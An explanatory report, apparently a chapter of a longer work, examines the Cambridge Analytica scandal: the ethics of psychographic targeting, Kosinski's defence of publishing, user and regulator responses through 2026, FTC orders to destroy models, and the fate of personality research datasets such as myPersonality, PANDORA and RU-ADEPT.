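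Their definition may also cover too much. Introverts were not told that the cosmetics advertisement "Beauty doesn't have to shout" was tailored to them, but a preference for quiet is hardly a weakness. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cambridge Analytica Scandal Casts Spotlight on Psychographics* (2018) quotes a more troubling example from a 2017 study by Matz and colleagues, in which an online casino could target people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. This would be wrong even if the casino announced what it was doing, which suggests that exploiting weaknesses is often worse than hiding the influence.

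### Four hard cases

The complaints come apart when applied to less typical cases:

| Case | Data out of its setting? | Undisclosed trait inferred? | Hidden influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSR collects a friend's data but never scores him | Yes | No | No |
| A volunteer donates her data, and a later, better model scores her | Only if the purpose changes | Yes, if the trait is one she kept to herself | Only if someone uses the score to influence her |
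| A program scores someone wrongly | Depends on how it got the data | No, but it attributes a false one | Perhaps an attempt |
| A canvasser reads a voter's mood at the door | No | No, because the voter shows it | Not normally |

The unscored friend is a realistic case, because Kogan distrusted scores based on only a few Likes. GSR wronged this man by taking his data even if it never used it, just as a stranger who copies a diary wrongs its owner even if he never reads it. The copy may also be misused later. SCL still had some of the data more than a year after Facebook demanded its deletion. Taking the data is also the best documented of the three wrongs, and it was done to the scored friends too.

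The volunteer agreed to research, so a more accurate estimate of the personality she had already described in a questionnaire seems unobjectionable. Using the same Likes to look for signs of depression would be different. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that no notice could have warned her, because nobody can list uses that don't exist yet, and that a notice explaining everything would be too complicated to understand. They recommend following medicine, where an ethics committee decides whether a study is acceptable before anyone asks a patient to consent.

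Kogan told CNN that his data gave a good picture of New Yorkers as a group but not of his interviewer, Anderson Cooper. A false score does not expose a person's secrets, but it can still harm them, because whoever uses the scores cannot tell which ones are false. In the earlier example, most of the men whom a program flagged as gay were straight. A government that persecuted everyone the program flagged would expose the gay men and falsely accuse the rest. The risk is smaller for a trait like extraversion, where a poor estimate reveals little and a mistake usually does little harm.

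The main objection to the third complaint is that tailoring is just ordinary persuasion. If a canvasser sees that a voter is anxious and talks gently about crime, few people would call it manipulation. Susser and colleagues could answer that the voter knows she wants his vote and can see her watching him. They don't consider a message manipulative just because people don't understand the psychology behind it. A smoker who sees a picture of diseased lungs on a packet can guess who put it there and why. But if the canvasser had looked up the voter's neuroticism score before she knocked, he would be wrong about how she had chosen her words, even though the conversation might sound the same. SCL's records linked scores to home addresses, so a campaign could have done this.

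This answer makes the wrong depend on what people expect, and expectations change. Many people now assume that advertisers tailor what they see. In the experiments described earlier, people still preferred the matching advertisement even when explicitly warned. If secrecy were the whole problem, telling people would make the practice acceptable even though it still influenced them.

### Did the scientists warn the public or equip the misusers?

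Kosinski objected mainly to inferring traits. In a 2017 interview quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, he said that "personalizing political messages is not wrong per se", but that it was wrong to use algorithms to uncover people's intimate traits behind their backs. His critics asked why, in that case, he had published a way to do it.

He told Morgan that warning people about a deadly flu virus does not make it deadly. He also compared his work to detonating a bomb in the laboratory to show the damage it could do, when others were already using the bomb. Some evidence supports him. Facebook had patented a similar technology in 2012, according to Matz, Appel and Kosinski, and the statistics in the 2013 paper were standard. Stillwell and Kosinski say they have given hundreds of talks about the risks.

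Some commentators nevertheless said Kosinski had inadvertently "enabled" Cambridge Analytica. Morgan cites a *Guardian* report on documents showing that SCL first learned from Kogan, in early 2014, that social media data could reveal personality. Susser and colleagues could "only surmise" that the 2013 paper had inspired Kogan's work. Kogan's evidence to Parliament suggests a closer connection, since he said he took over the modelling only after a plan to use Stillwell and Kosinski's models had failed.

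The fiercest criticism followed a later paper, in which Kosinski and Yilun Wang used more than 35,000 facial images from a dating website to predict sexual orientation. Their program distinguished gay from straight men in 81 percent of cases and gay from straight women in 71 percent. A mathematician told Kosinski on Twitter, "What you call academic research, I call weaponised algorithms". The Human Rights Campaign, an American gay rights group, called the study "junk science" that a brutal regime could use to persecute people. The method could be both unreliable and dangerous, because a regime might trust it anyway.

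Kosinski conceded that his warnings might give "some bad guys some bad ideas", but said that most of them already knew. That may be true of governments and Facebook, but it is less convincing about SCL, because Kosinski himself called Cambridge Analytica's staff "novices who didn't know what they were doing", and novices are the most likely to learn from a published paper.

The warning also had little effect for years. Kosinski recalled that when he tried to talk about privacy, people asked him about curly fries. He and his colleagues later wrote that it took the scandal "for people to finally listen". The paper may, however, have led Facebook to change the privacy of Likes.

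Discouraging publication has drawbacks, however. Zimmer (2018) lists Cambridge Analytica alongside earlier controversies over research data, including a 2014 study in which academics and Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds. Kosinski thought that Facebook would continue such experiments but stop reporting them. "We just bullied them into silence", he said. But many critics had objected to the experiment itself, and Facebook could have avoided their anger by asking users first.

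Since the statistics were already available, the researchers' most valuable asset was their data. Stillwell refused to hand it over, and he and Kosinski say they turned Kogan down. Morgan repeats a Swiss magazine's account that Kosinski broke off contact when he learned the company worked on elections. Kogan says they offered to sell their models and the talks failed over money. All three had reasons to protect their reputations. If Kogan is right, offering to sell the models is a more serious charge against Stillwell and Kosinski than publishing the paper.

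Both Kosinski's defence and the charge that he enabled Cambridge Analytica assume that the methods are powerful. That is more plausible for inferring sexual orientation or party affiliation than for changing votes, where the evidence suggests that the methods are much less effective than he believed.

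## How did the public and the regulators react?

After the scandal broke in March 2018, many Facebook users said they were worried, and some changed their settings, but few closed their accounts. Regulators and courts took longer to respond. The first fine, in Britain, was only £500,000. A judge in New Mexico imposed the largest penalty so far, $25 billion, in October 2026, twelve years after GSR collected the data.

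### Few people left Facebook

The hashtag #DeleteFacebook spread on Twitter within days of Wylie's disclosures. WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton, who had become a billionaire by selling the messaging service to Facebook, joined the campaign. People tweeted the hashtag almost 400,000 times. Even if every tweet had come from a different person who then closed an account, Facebook would have lost only about 0.02 percent of its more than two billion users. In a survey by the investment firm Raymond James, about 84 percent of Facebook users said they were concerned about how it used their data, but about 48 percent said they would not cut back. Zuckerberg said he had not seen "a meaningful number of people act" on the campaign.

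Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) gives a more detailed picture. It surveyed American adults between 29 May and 11 June 2018 and asked Facebook users what they had done in the previous 12 months. About 74 percent had done at least one of these three things:

| Action in the past year | All users | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 65 and over | Users who had downloaded their Facebook data |
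|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed privacy settings | 54% | 64% | About 33% | 79% |
| Took a break of several weeks or more | 42% | Similar | Similar | Not reported |
| Deleted the app from their phone | 26% | 44% | 12% | 47% |

People who had downloaded their data were much more likely to act, but they made up only 9 percent of users and may have cared more about privacy to begin with. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to have taken a break or deleted the app, although most Republicans thought social media companies censored political speech.

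These figures may not show a backlash, because they might be typical of any year, as Engadget (2018) pointed out. More than nine of the twelve months Pew asked about came before Wylie's disclosures. Facebook was also prompting people to review their settings that spring, because new European data protection rules took effect in May. And people had been changing their settings for years. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) cites a study in which 79 percent of users had already tightened theirs by early 2010.

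Deleting the app is also a mild step, since the account remains, as the Sun Journal notes. The percentages in Pew's survey describe current users, so they could not show how many people had closed their accounts. But the share of American adults who said they used Facebook hardly changed, going from 68 percent in January 2018 to 69 percent a year later. Worldwide, Facebook's monthly users rose from 2.13 billion at the end of 2017 to 2.32 billion at the end of 2018.

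People may have stayed on Facebook but been less active. The analytics company Mixpanel found that likes, posts and shares on the site fell by almost 20 percent in the year or so after April 2018. The scandal may have contributed, but younger people were already moving to Instagram, which Facebook also owned.

Investors sold Facebook shares when the scandal broke, and the company lost more than $100 billion in market value within days. The share price had recovered by 10 May, after Facebook reported record first-quarter revenue. It fell further on 26 July, when the company lost about $119 billion in value in a single day after warning that its growth would slow. The scandal may have contributed to that warning, since Facebook was spending more on privacy and security, but investors seem to have cared about the scandal mainly for its effect on profits.

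### Why worried people stayed

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the privacy paradox. LSE Business Review cites a survey in which 93 percent of Americans considered it important to control who could access information about them, yet only a small fraction of people ever read privacy policies. Several other explanations fit the evidence at least as well as the idea that people don't mind and say they do because it is the respectable answer.

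Many people object to particular uses of their data rather than to Facebook itself. In the survey described in the last section, twice as many social media users accepted targeting for event recommendations as for political messages. Deleting an account is a poor way to express that view, because the user also loses the event recommendations.

Some people did not think the scandal affected them. In 2020, Hinds, Williams and Joinson reported interviews with 30 people in Britain who had not deleted their accounts or rushed to change their settings. Many considered themselves immune to psychologically tailored advertisements, and few understood how a computer could use their friends' data to learn about them. They may have been right about the advertisements, since the evidence that psychological targeting works is weak.

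Leaving Facebook would also have achieved little, because GSR already had the data and deleting an account in 2018 would not have retrieved it. Leaving might have protected users from a similar company in the future, but they would certainly have lost touch with some friends.

Finally, people's behaviour is weak evidence of what they want if the controls mislead them. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook's privacy settings misled users. If a user let only friends see her posts, Facebook could still pass her data to any app those friends used, unless she also found a separate page for app settings and opted out there. In May 2012 Facebook added a warning about this to its main privacy page, but it removed the warning at the end of the year, four months after it had become subject to an FTC order not to mislead people about privacy. Two later tools, Privacy Shortcuts and Privacy Checkup, didn't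 include the warning either. A user who chose the strictest setting on the main page and then stopped worrying did care about privacy, but she had good reason to think she was protected.

### The cases against Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Hardly any of the resulting cases asked whether it is lawful to infer someone's personality. Most concerned broken promises or poor security, because existing law already covered those:

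| Who brought the case | Legal ground | Money | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British regulator (ICO) | Failing to protect users' data | £500,000 | Settled in October 2019 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Misleading investors | $100 million | Settled in July 2019 |
| FTC, against Facebook | Breaking a 2012 privacy order | $5 billion | 20-year order |
| FTC, against Kogan and Nix | Deceiving the app's users | None | Final in December 2019 |
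| FTC, against Cambridge Analytica | Deceiving the app's users and making false claims about a privacy scheme | None | Final order in November 2019 |
| Facebook users in the US | Sharing data without permission | $725 million | Settled in 2022 |
| Australian regulator | Disclosing data and failing to protect it | A$50 million | Settled in December 2024 |
| Canadian regulator | Lack of meaningful consent and poor safeguards | None | Appeal court ruled against Facebook in September 2024 |
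| Shareholders, against directors and executives | Failing to make the company obey the 2012 order | $190 million | Settled in 2025 |
| 48 US states | Various claims, some tied to Cambridge Analytica | $18 billion | Settled in 2026 |
| New Mexico | Misleading consumers about privacy | $25 billion | Judge's order of October 2026 |

The British fine, about $663,000, was the largest the law allowed at the time of the offence. Facebook earned that much roughly every six minutes in 2018. The company appealed, then agreed to pay without admitting liability. In a separate British case, David Carroll, an American professor, had asked SCL for the data it held about him. A court fined SCL Elections £15,000 in January 2019 for ignoring the ICO's order to comply, and SCL went out of business without giving him everything he asked for. In 2020 Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running British companies.

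The SEC protects investors, so its case concerned what Facebook had told them. The company had known since 2015 that Kogan had passed on users' data, but for more than two years it continued to describe such misuse only as something that might happen. Shareholders brought a similar class action. Facebook asked the US Supreme Court to stop it, but in November 2024 the court declined to decide the matter, so the case continued.

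Facebook users brought a class action against the company over the data that Cambridge Analytica and other companies had received. In December 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay them $725 million. Millions of people claimed a share, so the average payment was about $30.

The Australian and Canadian cases dealt more directly with the friends of people who had installed the apps. Only 53 people in Australia had installed Kogan's app, but the regulator said that it had exposed the data of 311,127 Australians to possible disclosure, almost 6,000 per installation. In Canada, a lower court rejected the regulator's case, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2024 and held that Facebook had not obtained meaningful consent from either the people who installed such apps or their friends. The regulator had no power to fine Facebook, so the ruling cost the company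 much less than the American cases, although it more directly addressed what had angered people.

### The $5 billion settlement

The FTC could seek a large penalty from Facebook only because the company was already under an order. In 2011 the agency had accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy. They settled, and the resulting order, which became final in August 2012, prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how it shared people's data. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this sort, but it can seek a civil penalty when a company breaks an order. In 2019 the maximum was $42,530 per violation.

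The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order in several ways, most of which had nothing to do with Cambridge Analytica. The main allegation was that Facebook had promised in 2014 to stop letting developers collect data about users' friends, but let some favoured developers continue until at least June 2018. The agency also said that whether Facebook punished an app for breaking its rules often depended on how much money the app brought in. The company had also collected phone numbers for security and used them for advertising, which the FTC treated as a new deception rather than a breach of the order.

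In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for 2018. The previous record for a privacy case was $275 million, against the credit agency Equifax. Facebook also had to accept new duties for 20 years:

- An independent committee of its board oversees privacy, and shareholders can dismiss a member only by a large majority.
- Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and faces civil or criminal penalties if he does so falsely.
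- An outside assessor checks the programme every two years and must not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say.
- Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new product before launching it.
- App developers must justify the data they ask for, and Facebook must cut off those that don't.
- Facebook must report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it.

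The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Chopra, one of the dissenters, complained that these duties required Facebook to document its decisions without limiting what it could decide. He compared this to asking carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of making them install them. For example, Facebook could merge data from its different services as long as it recorded the risks. The privacy committee could not veto anything. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60 percent of the shareholder votes, which was too few to dismiss a committee member under the two-thirds rule but gave him great influence over who joined the board.

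Chopra's other main objection was that the settlement shielded Zuckerberg and other executives. The majority cited no interview with any of them under oath. By contrast, the FTC had charged Nix personally, although his company was tiny compared with Facebook. The settlement also released Facebook from all claims that it had broken the 2012 order before June 2019, including violations the FTC hadn't discovered. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Announces $5 Billion Fine Against Facebook, Other Privacy Settlement Terms* (2019), the second dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, called the release "far too broad" and said the FTC should have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

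In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2019) defended the FTC's settlement with Facebook. She described the new duties as speed bumps for Zuckerberg, and argued that he could no longer decide alone how to handle people's data. She shared some of the concern about how companies collect and profit from data, but thought that Congress, not an agency enforcing one order, should decide what companies may do with it. Congress had criticised the FTC for overstepping its powers in the 1970s.

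Wilson was right about the limits of the FTC's authority, but this doesn't answer the complaint about the executives, since the FTC clearly had the power to question them. Shareholders later pursued the same complaint in Delaware. They sued Zuckerberg and other directors and executives for about $8 billion, partly on the ground that the company had overpaid the FTC to protect him from personal liability. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg testified.

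### Were the penalties too small to deter?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected cost of breaking the law exceeds the gain:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the law

Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by breaking an order and expects a one in four chance of a penalty. A $5 billion fine would have an expected cost of $1.25 billion, so breaking the order would still be profitable on average. The fine would have to exceed $8 billion to deter the company.

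Chopra argued along these lines that a penalty should be well above what the company gained, since otherwise the company could break even or profit. In 2012 the FTC had made Google pay $22.5 million for breaking an order, when it estimated that Google had gained at most $4 million. By the formula above, a penalty that large relative to the gain would deter any company that saw at least an 18 percent chance of having to pay it. The FTC's majority gave no such estimate for Facebook. Chopra thought Facebook's gain was probably well above $5 billion, because the friend permission attracted developers and their apps kept people on the site.

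But he did not calculate the gain either, and some of his evidence is weak. He wrote that as many as 75 percent of users might have wanted to restrict their settings further, and cited Pew's 74 percent in support. Pew's figure, however, includes people who only took a break or deleted the app. Only 54 percent had changed their privacy settings, and Pew did not report how many of them had made the settings stricter.

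Others thought the fine was large enough or even too large. Polonetsky (2019), in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*, noted that it was more than twice the most a European regulator could have imposed under the new EU rules. Chopra responded to the same comparison by saying that Facebook had committed many violations over many years, each of which might have counted separately in Europe. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High* disputed Chopra's claim that the FTC could recover a company's unlawful gains without the Justice Department's help. The institute pointed out that a federal appeals court had ruled in August 2019 that the provision the FTC often used for this purpose did not authorise it. The Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2021, in a case about payday loans, so a court might have rejected that part of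 Chopra's plan, though civil penalties would still have been available.

Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, MIT Technology Review reported, and critics took this as proof that the company had got off lightly. The rise is weaker evidence than they claimed, because Facebook had told investors three months earlier to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion. Investors had already allowed for it and may have been relieved that it was no worse.

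In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of failing to comply fully with the new order, including by misleading parents about a messaging app for children. Meta disputed this. If the FTC was right, the $5 billion penalty and two decades of supervision were not enough to make the company comply fully.

### The states go further

At a meeting in December 2019, Chopra urged state attorneys general to continue where the FTC had stopped, telling them that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*). At the time, 45 states were looking into how Facebook treated competitors and people's data.

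The states eventually obtained far more money from Meta than the FTC did. Digital Journal's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 states, some tied to Cambridge Analytica. New Mexico took its own case to trial. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about privacy, and in October the judge ordered it to pay $25 billion. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called this one of the largest verdicts, if not the largest, that any single state had won against the company.

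The penalty comes to nearly $12,000 for each of New Mexico's roughly 2.1 million residents. The 48 states that settled will receive an average of $375 million each, and the FTC's $5 billion penalty came to about $27 per daily Facebook user in the United States and Canada. These large differences show how much a penalty can depend on which law applies and whether the company settles.

The New Mexico verdict supports the dissenters' view that the FTC could have obtained more in court. It doesn't prove this, because the FTC would have had to argue under federal law before a different judge, and an appeal could still reduce New Mexico's award. But penalties of $18 billion and $25 billion strongly suggest that American law can produce a sum large enough to matter to a company of Meta's size.

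The delay in the penalties is now a better reason than their size to doubt that they deter companies. Kogan collected the data in 2014, but much of the cost falls on people who own Meta's shares in 2026, and the managers who designed the friend permission may have left by now. A company deciding whether to launch a profitable feature may not worry much about even a huge penalty if it could arrive twelve years later.

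### The order to destroy the models

The FTC's cases against Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Nix involved no fines, since none of them had been under an earlier order. The cases were also narrower than most people would expect. Phillips explains that the FTC charged Cambridge Analytica only with deception, which requires a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. The deceptive claim was the app's false promise about identifiable information, which only the people who took the survey saw. Tens of millions of their friends had received no promise, so the deception charge didn't cover them. The FTC could have argued that collecting the friends' data was unfair, which the same law also prohibits, but it didn't.

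Kogan and Nix agreed in settlements with the FTC to delete the data and any work based on it, and the commissioners gave the settlements final approval by five votes to none, according to Next TV's *FTC Finalizes Cambridge Analytica Exec Smackdown*. The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica required the company to destroy everything that came even partly from the app's data, "including any algorithms or equations". The company had ten days from when the order took effect, or from when it got the material back if a regulator such as the ICO was holding it. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

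The words about algorithms matter because a personality model can still work after its owner deletes the data used to build it. In the earlier example with five Facebook users, suppose a regulator makes a company delete all five users' Likes and questionnaire scores but lets it keep the openness formula and the weights for each page. The company can no longer look up Ana or Ben, but it can still estimate the openness of Fay, the new user who had Liked only the meditation page. Deleting the original data does not protect Fay, who was never in it, or anyone else whose Likes the company obtains later.

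The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the personality scores as well as the data the app had collected. Otherwise, the company could have deleted a voter's Likes and kept its estimate of his neuroticism, which was the part it wanted to sell. The FTC has since used the same remedy against other companies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures, and in 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any algorithms developed from children's data.

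Cambridge Analytica had to destroy its models, but Facebook could keep building better ones for its advertising business as long as it documented the privacy risks. Chopra called Cambridge Analytica's methods a small-scale version of Facebook's own, since Facebook also used people's past behaviour to predict which advertisements would influence them.

An order to destroy models is also difficult to enforce, because it is hard to prove that no copy remains. Nix had already signed a false certificate of deletion in 2017. A false statement under the new order would be perjury, but Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and had little reason to search its files carefully. The FTC also acknowledged that other people or companies still had the data or models based on it. The order applied to them only if they were the company's successors, or were working with it and knew about the order.

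Even perfect compliance would not have stopped anyone from building a similar model with other data. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can now infer people's politics from ordinary online conversations, without a purpose-built dataset.

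## What happened to the personality datasets?

The FTC's order to destroy data and models covered only what Kogan's app had collected, not myPersonality, the older research dataset that David Stillwell had refused to give SCL. But Stillwell and Michal Kosinski stopped sharing myPersonality in April 2018, within weeks of Wylie's disclosures, and researchers have not found a replacement that matches its size and quality.

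### A quiz for fifty friends

Stillwell meant to share his questionnaire with his 50 Facebook friends. Their friends took it too, and soon thousands of people were joining every day. Kosinski began working on the project in 2009. The two closed the app in 2012 because they had no time to maintain it.

Users could take a test without donating their Facebook data. Those who wanted to donate had to agree to a consent statement and then confirm their choice in a Facebook pop-up. Stillwell and Kosinski say the app, unlike GSR's, never recorded anything about users' friends. Facebook later said it had no evidence that the app had done so.

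Sources disagree on how many people donated their data. The founders' figure of 40 percent of six million users comes to 2.4 million, but *New Scientist* put the number at 3.1 million and Facebook at about four million. A Facebook spokesperson told Fleishman (2018, *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues*) that the company's figure was its best estimate of how many people had installed the app, so it may include people who took a test but declined to donate.

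Stillwell and Kosinski removed the names and let other researchers apply for the data. About 280 people at nearly 150 institutions registered, and they published more than 100 papers. According to VICE News, the recipients included researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and all had to promise not to identify anyone.

Kogan also received the data. Stillwell and Kosinski say that he and his students used it for academic projects in 2013 and 2014, and that he later assured the University of Cambridge he had deleted it and had never used it in his work for SCL. VICE News reported that Kogan had helped develop myPersonality, but that is probably a mistake, since by the founders' account he first got access a year after the app had closed.

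### The leak and the ban

Facebook suspended myPersonality on 7 April 2018, three weeks after Wylie's disclosures, saying it might have broken the company's policies. Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the data the same month.

In May, *New Scientist* reported that outsiders had been able to get into the database for about four years. A professor at an American university had put a username and password in a public file for students on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stillwell and Kosinski say that they closed the professor's account when they learned of this in April, and that it was the only such incident in nine years of sharing.

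The leak mattered more because removing names had not made the data anonymous. The privacy researcher Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye told *New Scientist*, "Any data set that has enough attributes is extremely hard to anonymize." Each record had an ID number but could still include the person's age, gender, location and status updates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3.1 million donors were spread evenly over 50 ages, two genders and 2,000 towns. Each combination would fit about 16 people. Anyone who remembered a status update by one of them could find that person's record and read the attached test scores. In a small town, age and gender alone might be enough to identify someone.

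Facebook banned the app permanently on 22 August. Archibong (2018) explained in *An Update on Our App Investigation* that the app's creators had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook said it would notify about four million people that someone might have misused their data. It had investigated thousands of apps since March and suspended more than 400, but the only other app it had banned was Kogan's.

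### Conflicting accounts

Stillwell disputed the ban in statements to several outlets, including the Cambridge student newspaper *Varsity*. The security publication *SC Magazine* repeated the *New Scientist* investigation's more serious allegation that he and Kosinski had offered the data to companies.

| Question | Stillwell and Kosinski | Facebook or the press |
|---|---|---|
| Did they refuse an audit? | Stillwell was willing to provide whatever Facebook's terms entitled it to | They refused |
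| Did they break Facebook's rules? | Facebook never identified a term they had broken | They protected the data poorly |
| Were the data anonymous? | Yes | A program could identify millions of people |
| Did they use the data commercially? | They never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose | They shared data with companies (Facebook) and offered it for advertising through a firm called Cambridge Personality Research (SC Magazine) |

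Facebook has the stronger argument about the audit. Fleishman asked Stillwell by email whether he had declined one, and Stillwell would not say. Stillwell's offer to provide what the terms required also leaves unclear who would decide what they required.

Stillwell's main defence was that users had given "all necessary consents", but this did not answer Facebook's complaint, because people who donate data to research have not agreed to let anyone with a leaked password read it. His claim that the data were anonymous is also no longer credible, at least for records that included status updates.

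It is harder to tell whether the data was used commercially. Facebook's statement and the founders' denial could both be true, because a researcher employed by Microsoft could use the data for a purely academic study. SC Magazine's allegation contradicts the denial but gives no details of any sale. The founders say they considered some start-ups' ideas for products and built prototypes before deciding that they preferred academic careers. Their denial covers sharing users' data but not selling models built from it, which Kogan says they offered to do for SCL.

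Stillwell called the ban "nonsensical and purely for PR reasons", because nobody had used the app since July 2012. He had a point, as Facebook had known about the research for years. It invited him to a workshop in 2011 and Kosinski to a symposium in 2015, and some of its researchers had registered for the data. Stillwell also told the BBC that the app had been "certified" as complying with Facebook's terms soon after its launch (*Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app*, 2018). Yet Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress in April 2018 that Facebook had only just learned of a whole programme of such research at Cambridge. Knowing about the research did not mean that Facebook knew about the leaked password, however, and the leak was a good reason to warn users, even though banning an app that nobody used did not protect them.

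Zuckerberg also said Facebook was considering legal action against the University of Cambridge. After the ban, a university spokesperson told Varsity that it "does not own or control the app or data". Stillwell had created the app privately in 2007, five years before he joined the university, and kept the data on servers outside it. The university may well be right about ownership, but it had benefited from the project. Its Cambridge Psychometrics Centre, where Stillwell was deputy director, advertised myPersonality on its website as "one of the largest social science research databases in history".

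### Did the scandal close myPersonality?

myPersonality stopped collecting data almost six years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the scandal cannot be the reason it stopped. Even without the scandal, the dataset's Likes and posts would have become more outdated as Facebook changed.

The scandal probably hastened the end of sharing. The founders said that maintaining the data, vetting projects, answering inquiries and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people. This is plausible, since new European data protection rules were about to take effect. But they had managed the work for nine years, and they stopped in the same month that Facebook suspended the app and they learned about the leaked password. The scandal also added to their workload by bringing more inquiries and scrutiny. They might have stopped within a year or two anyway, but it is hard to believe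 they would have chosen that month.

The August ban changed little for researchers, who had already lost access. It also could not remove the data from Stillwell's servers or retrieve copies others had downloaded.

One small part of myPersonality remained public. In 2013 the founders had released about 10,000 status updates from 250 users for a research workshop. Novikov and colleagues found that almost 30 of the 220 papers they reviewed used this sample, making it the most used dataset in their review. By contrast, one study of the full collection had Big Five scores for 115,864 English-speaking users.

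A sample of 250 is too small to show reliably which methods work. Suppose a team builds a model from 200 of these people and tests it on the other 50. If the model's true correlation with the questionnaire scores is 0.3, the measured correlation will fall between about 0.02 and 0.53 in 95 percent of cases. The team could conclude that a mediocre method was useless or that it was better than any published. With 115,864 people in the test, the result would almost always be within 0.01 of the true value.

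### Personality types from Reddit

Without myPersonality, researchers needed another source of personality labels. Jan Šnajder and Matej Gjurković of the University of Zagreb turned to Reddit, a discussion site where people write under pseudonyms. In forums about the MBTI, users often display their type beside their name in a short tag called a flair. A program can easily recognise a type such as "INTP" in a flair, so the researchers could label thousands of people. They named the dataset MBTI9k after its roughly 9,000 users.

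Big Five scores were much harder to collect because people report them in many different ways. Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020), in *PANDORA Talks*, describe how they added them to create PANDORA:

1. They searched for comments that contained "agreeableness", "openness" and "extraversion", the three trait names that people were most likely to spell correctly.
2. They looked at the post each comment replied to and used any link in it to work out which test the person had taken.
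3. They discarded results from services that guess personality from text, since a model trained on those would have learned from another model's guesses.
4. They extracted the scores with a program and checked each one by hand. The program was right about 80 percent of the time, and they corrected the rest themselves.
5. They trained another program to recognise a test from the format of its results, which let them label about 600 more people whose posts had no link.
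6. They converted everything to percentiles. If someone described a score only as "rock-bottom", they assigned it a number.

PANDORA includes Big Five scores for 1,608 people and MBTI types for 9,084, and 393 people have both. The Big Five scores come from at least 12 different tests, so two people at the 70th percentile for openness may have answered different questions and been ranked against different groups of people.

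Gjurković and colleagues also tested whether the plentiful MBTI types could make up for the shortage of Big Five scores. They trained a program to predict MBTI types from comments, then used the people with both labels to work out how those predictions related to Big Five scores. For people who had only Big Five scores, the correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.15 for openness to 0.27 for extraversion. Adding the predicted types to an ordinary model based on word use raised its correlation for extraversion from 0.33 to 0.39 but slightly lowered it for openness.

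People who post their personality scores on Reddit are not typical of the public. PANDORA's users averaged 25.7 years old and scored, on average, at about the 63rd percentile for openness and the 37th for extraversion. The MBTI labels are even more lopsided, with 79 percent of the users calling themselves introverted and 89 percent "intuitive" rather than "sensing". A program that labelled everyone intuitive would be right 89 percent of the time, so a high accuracy figure on this dataset may mean very little.

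### Asking people first

A team mostly at the University of Maryland asked for permission instead. For *RU-ADEPT*, Rytting, Novak and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,311 native Russian speakers through a survey company. Each had an account on VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, and agreed to share it. They completed the BFI-2, the modern Big Five questionnaire, and a test of three darker traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people.

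Participants logged in to VK directly, so the researchers never saw their passwords. Every page had a link for leaving the study, and clicking it marked the person's data for deletion.

Some people who consented still provided poor data. In the first round, 28 people gave the same answer to more than 90 percent of the questions on at least one of the tests. In the second round, a program detected this and offered people another chance, then excluded five who did it again. Many participants had also written too little to analyse, so the researchers began to require about 1,200 words of each person's own writing on at least one site. They usually estimated the word count from the number of posts.

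Even so, more than half of the words in the finished dataset come from VK reposts, which other people may have written. Participants average about 290 VK posts of their own, while PANDORA has about 1,700 comments per person.

The researchers removed names, places, organisations, web addresses, contact details, dates and long numbers from the text. They supply each post in three versions, which would treat an invented sentence roughly like this:

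| Version | "Olga lives in Kazan" becomes |
|---|---|
| Deleted | lives in |
| Replaced with a tag | PERSON-1 lives in PLACE-1 |
| Replaced with an ordinary word | She lives here |

Deleting names reveals the least but damages the grammar, which is a problem for a program that learns from sentence structure. Replacing names with tags shows that the writer mentioned a person or place. Replacing them with ordinary words keeps the sentence readable, but a program could mistake those words for the writer's own and conclude that the writer uses an unusual number of pronouns.

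All of these versions leave the rest of the sentence visible. Fang and colleagues point out that anyone can paste a public post into a search engine and find its author, and they think truly anonymising social media posts is probably impossible. They suggest sharing paraphrases or artificial text with similar properties, though nobody yet knows how well either protects people. A paraphrase might also remove the quirks of style that researchers want to study.

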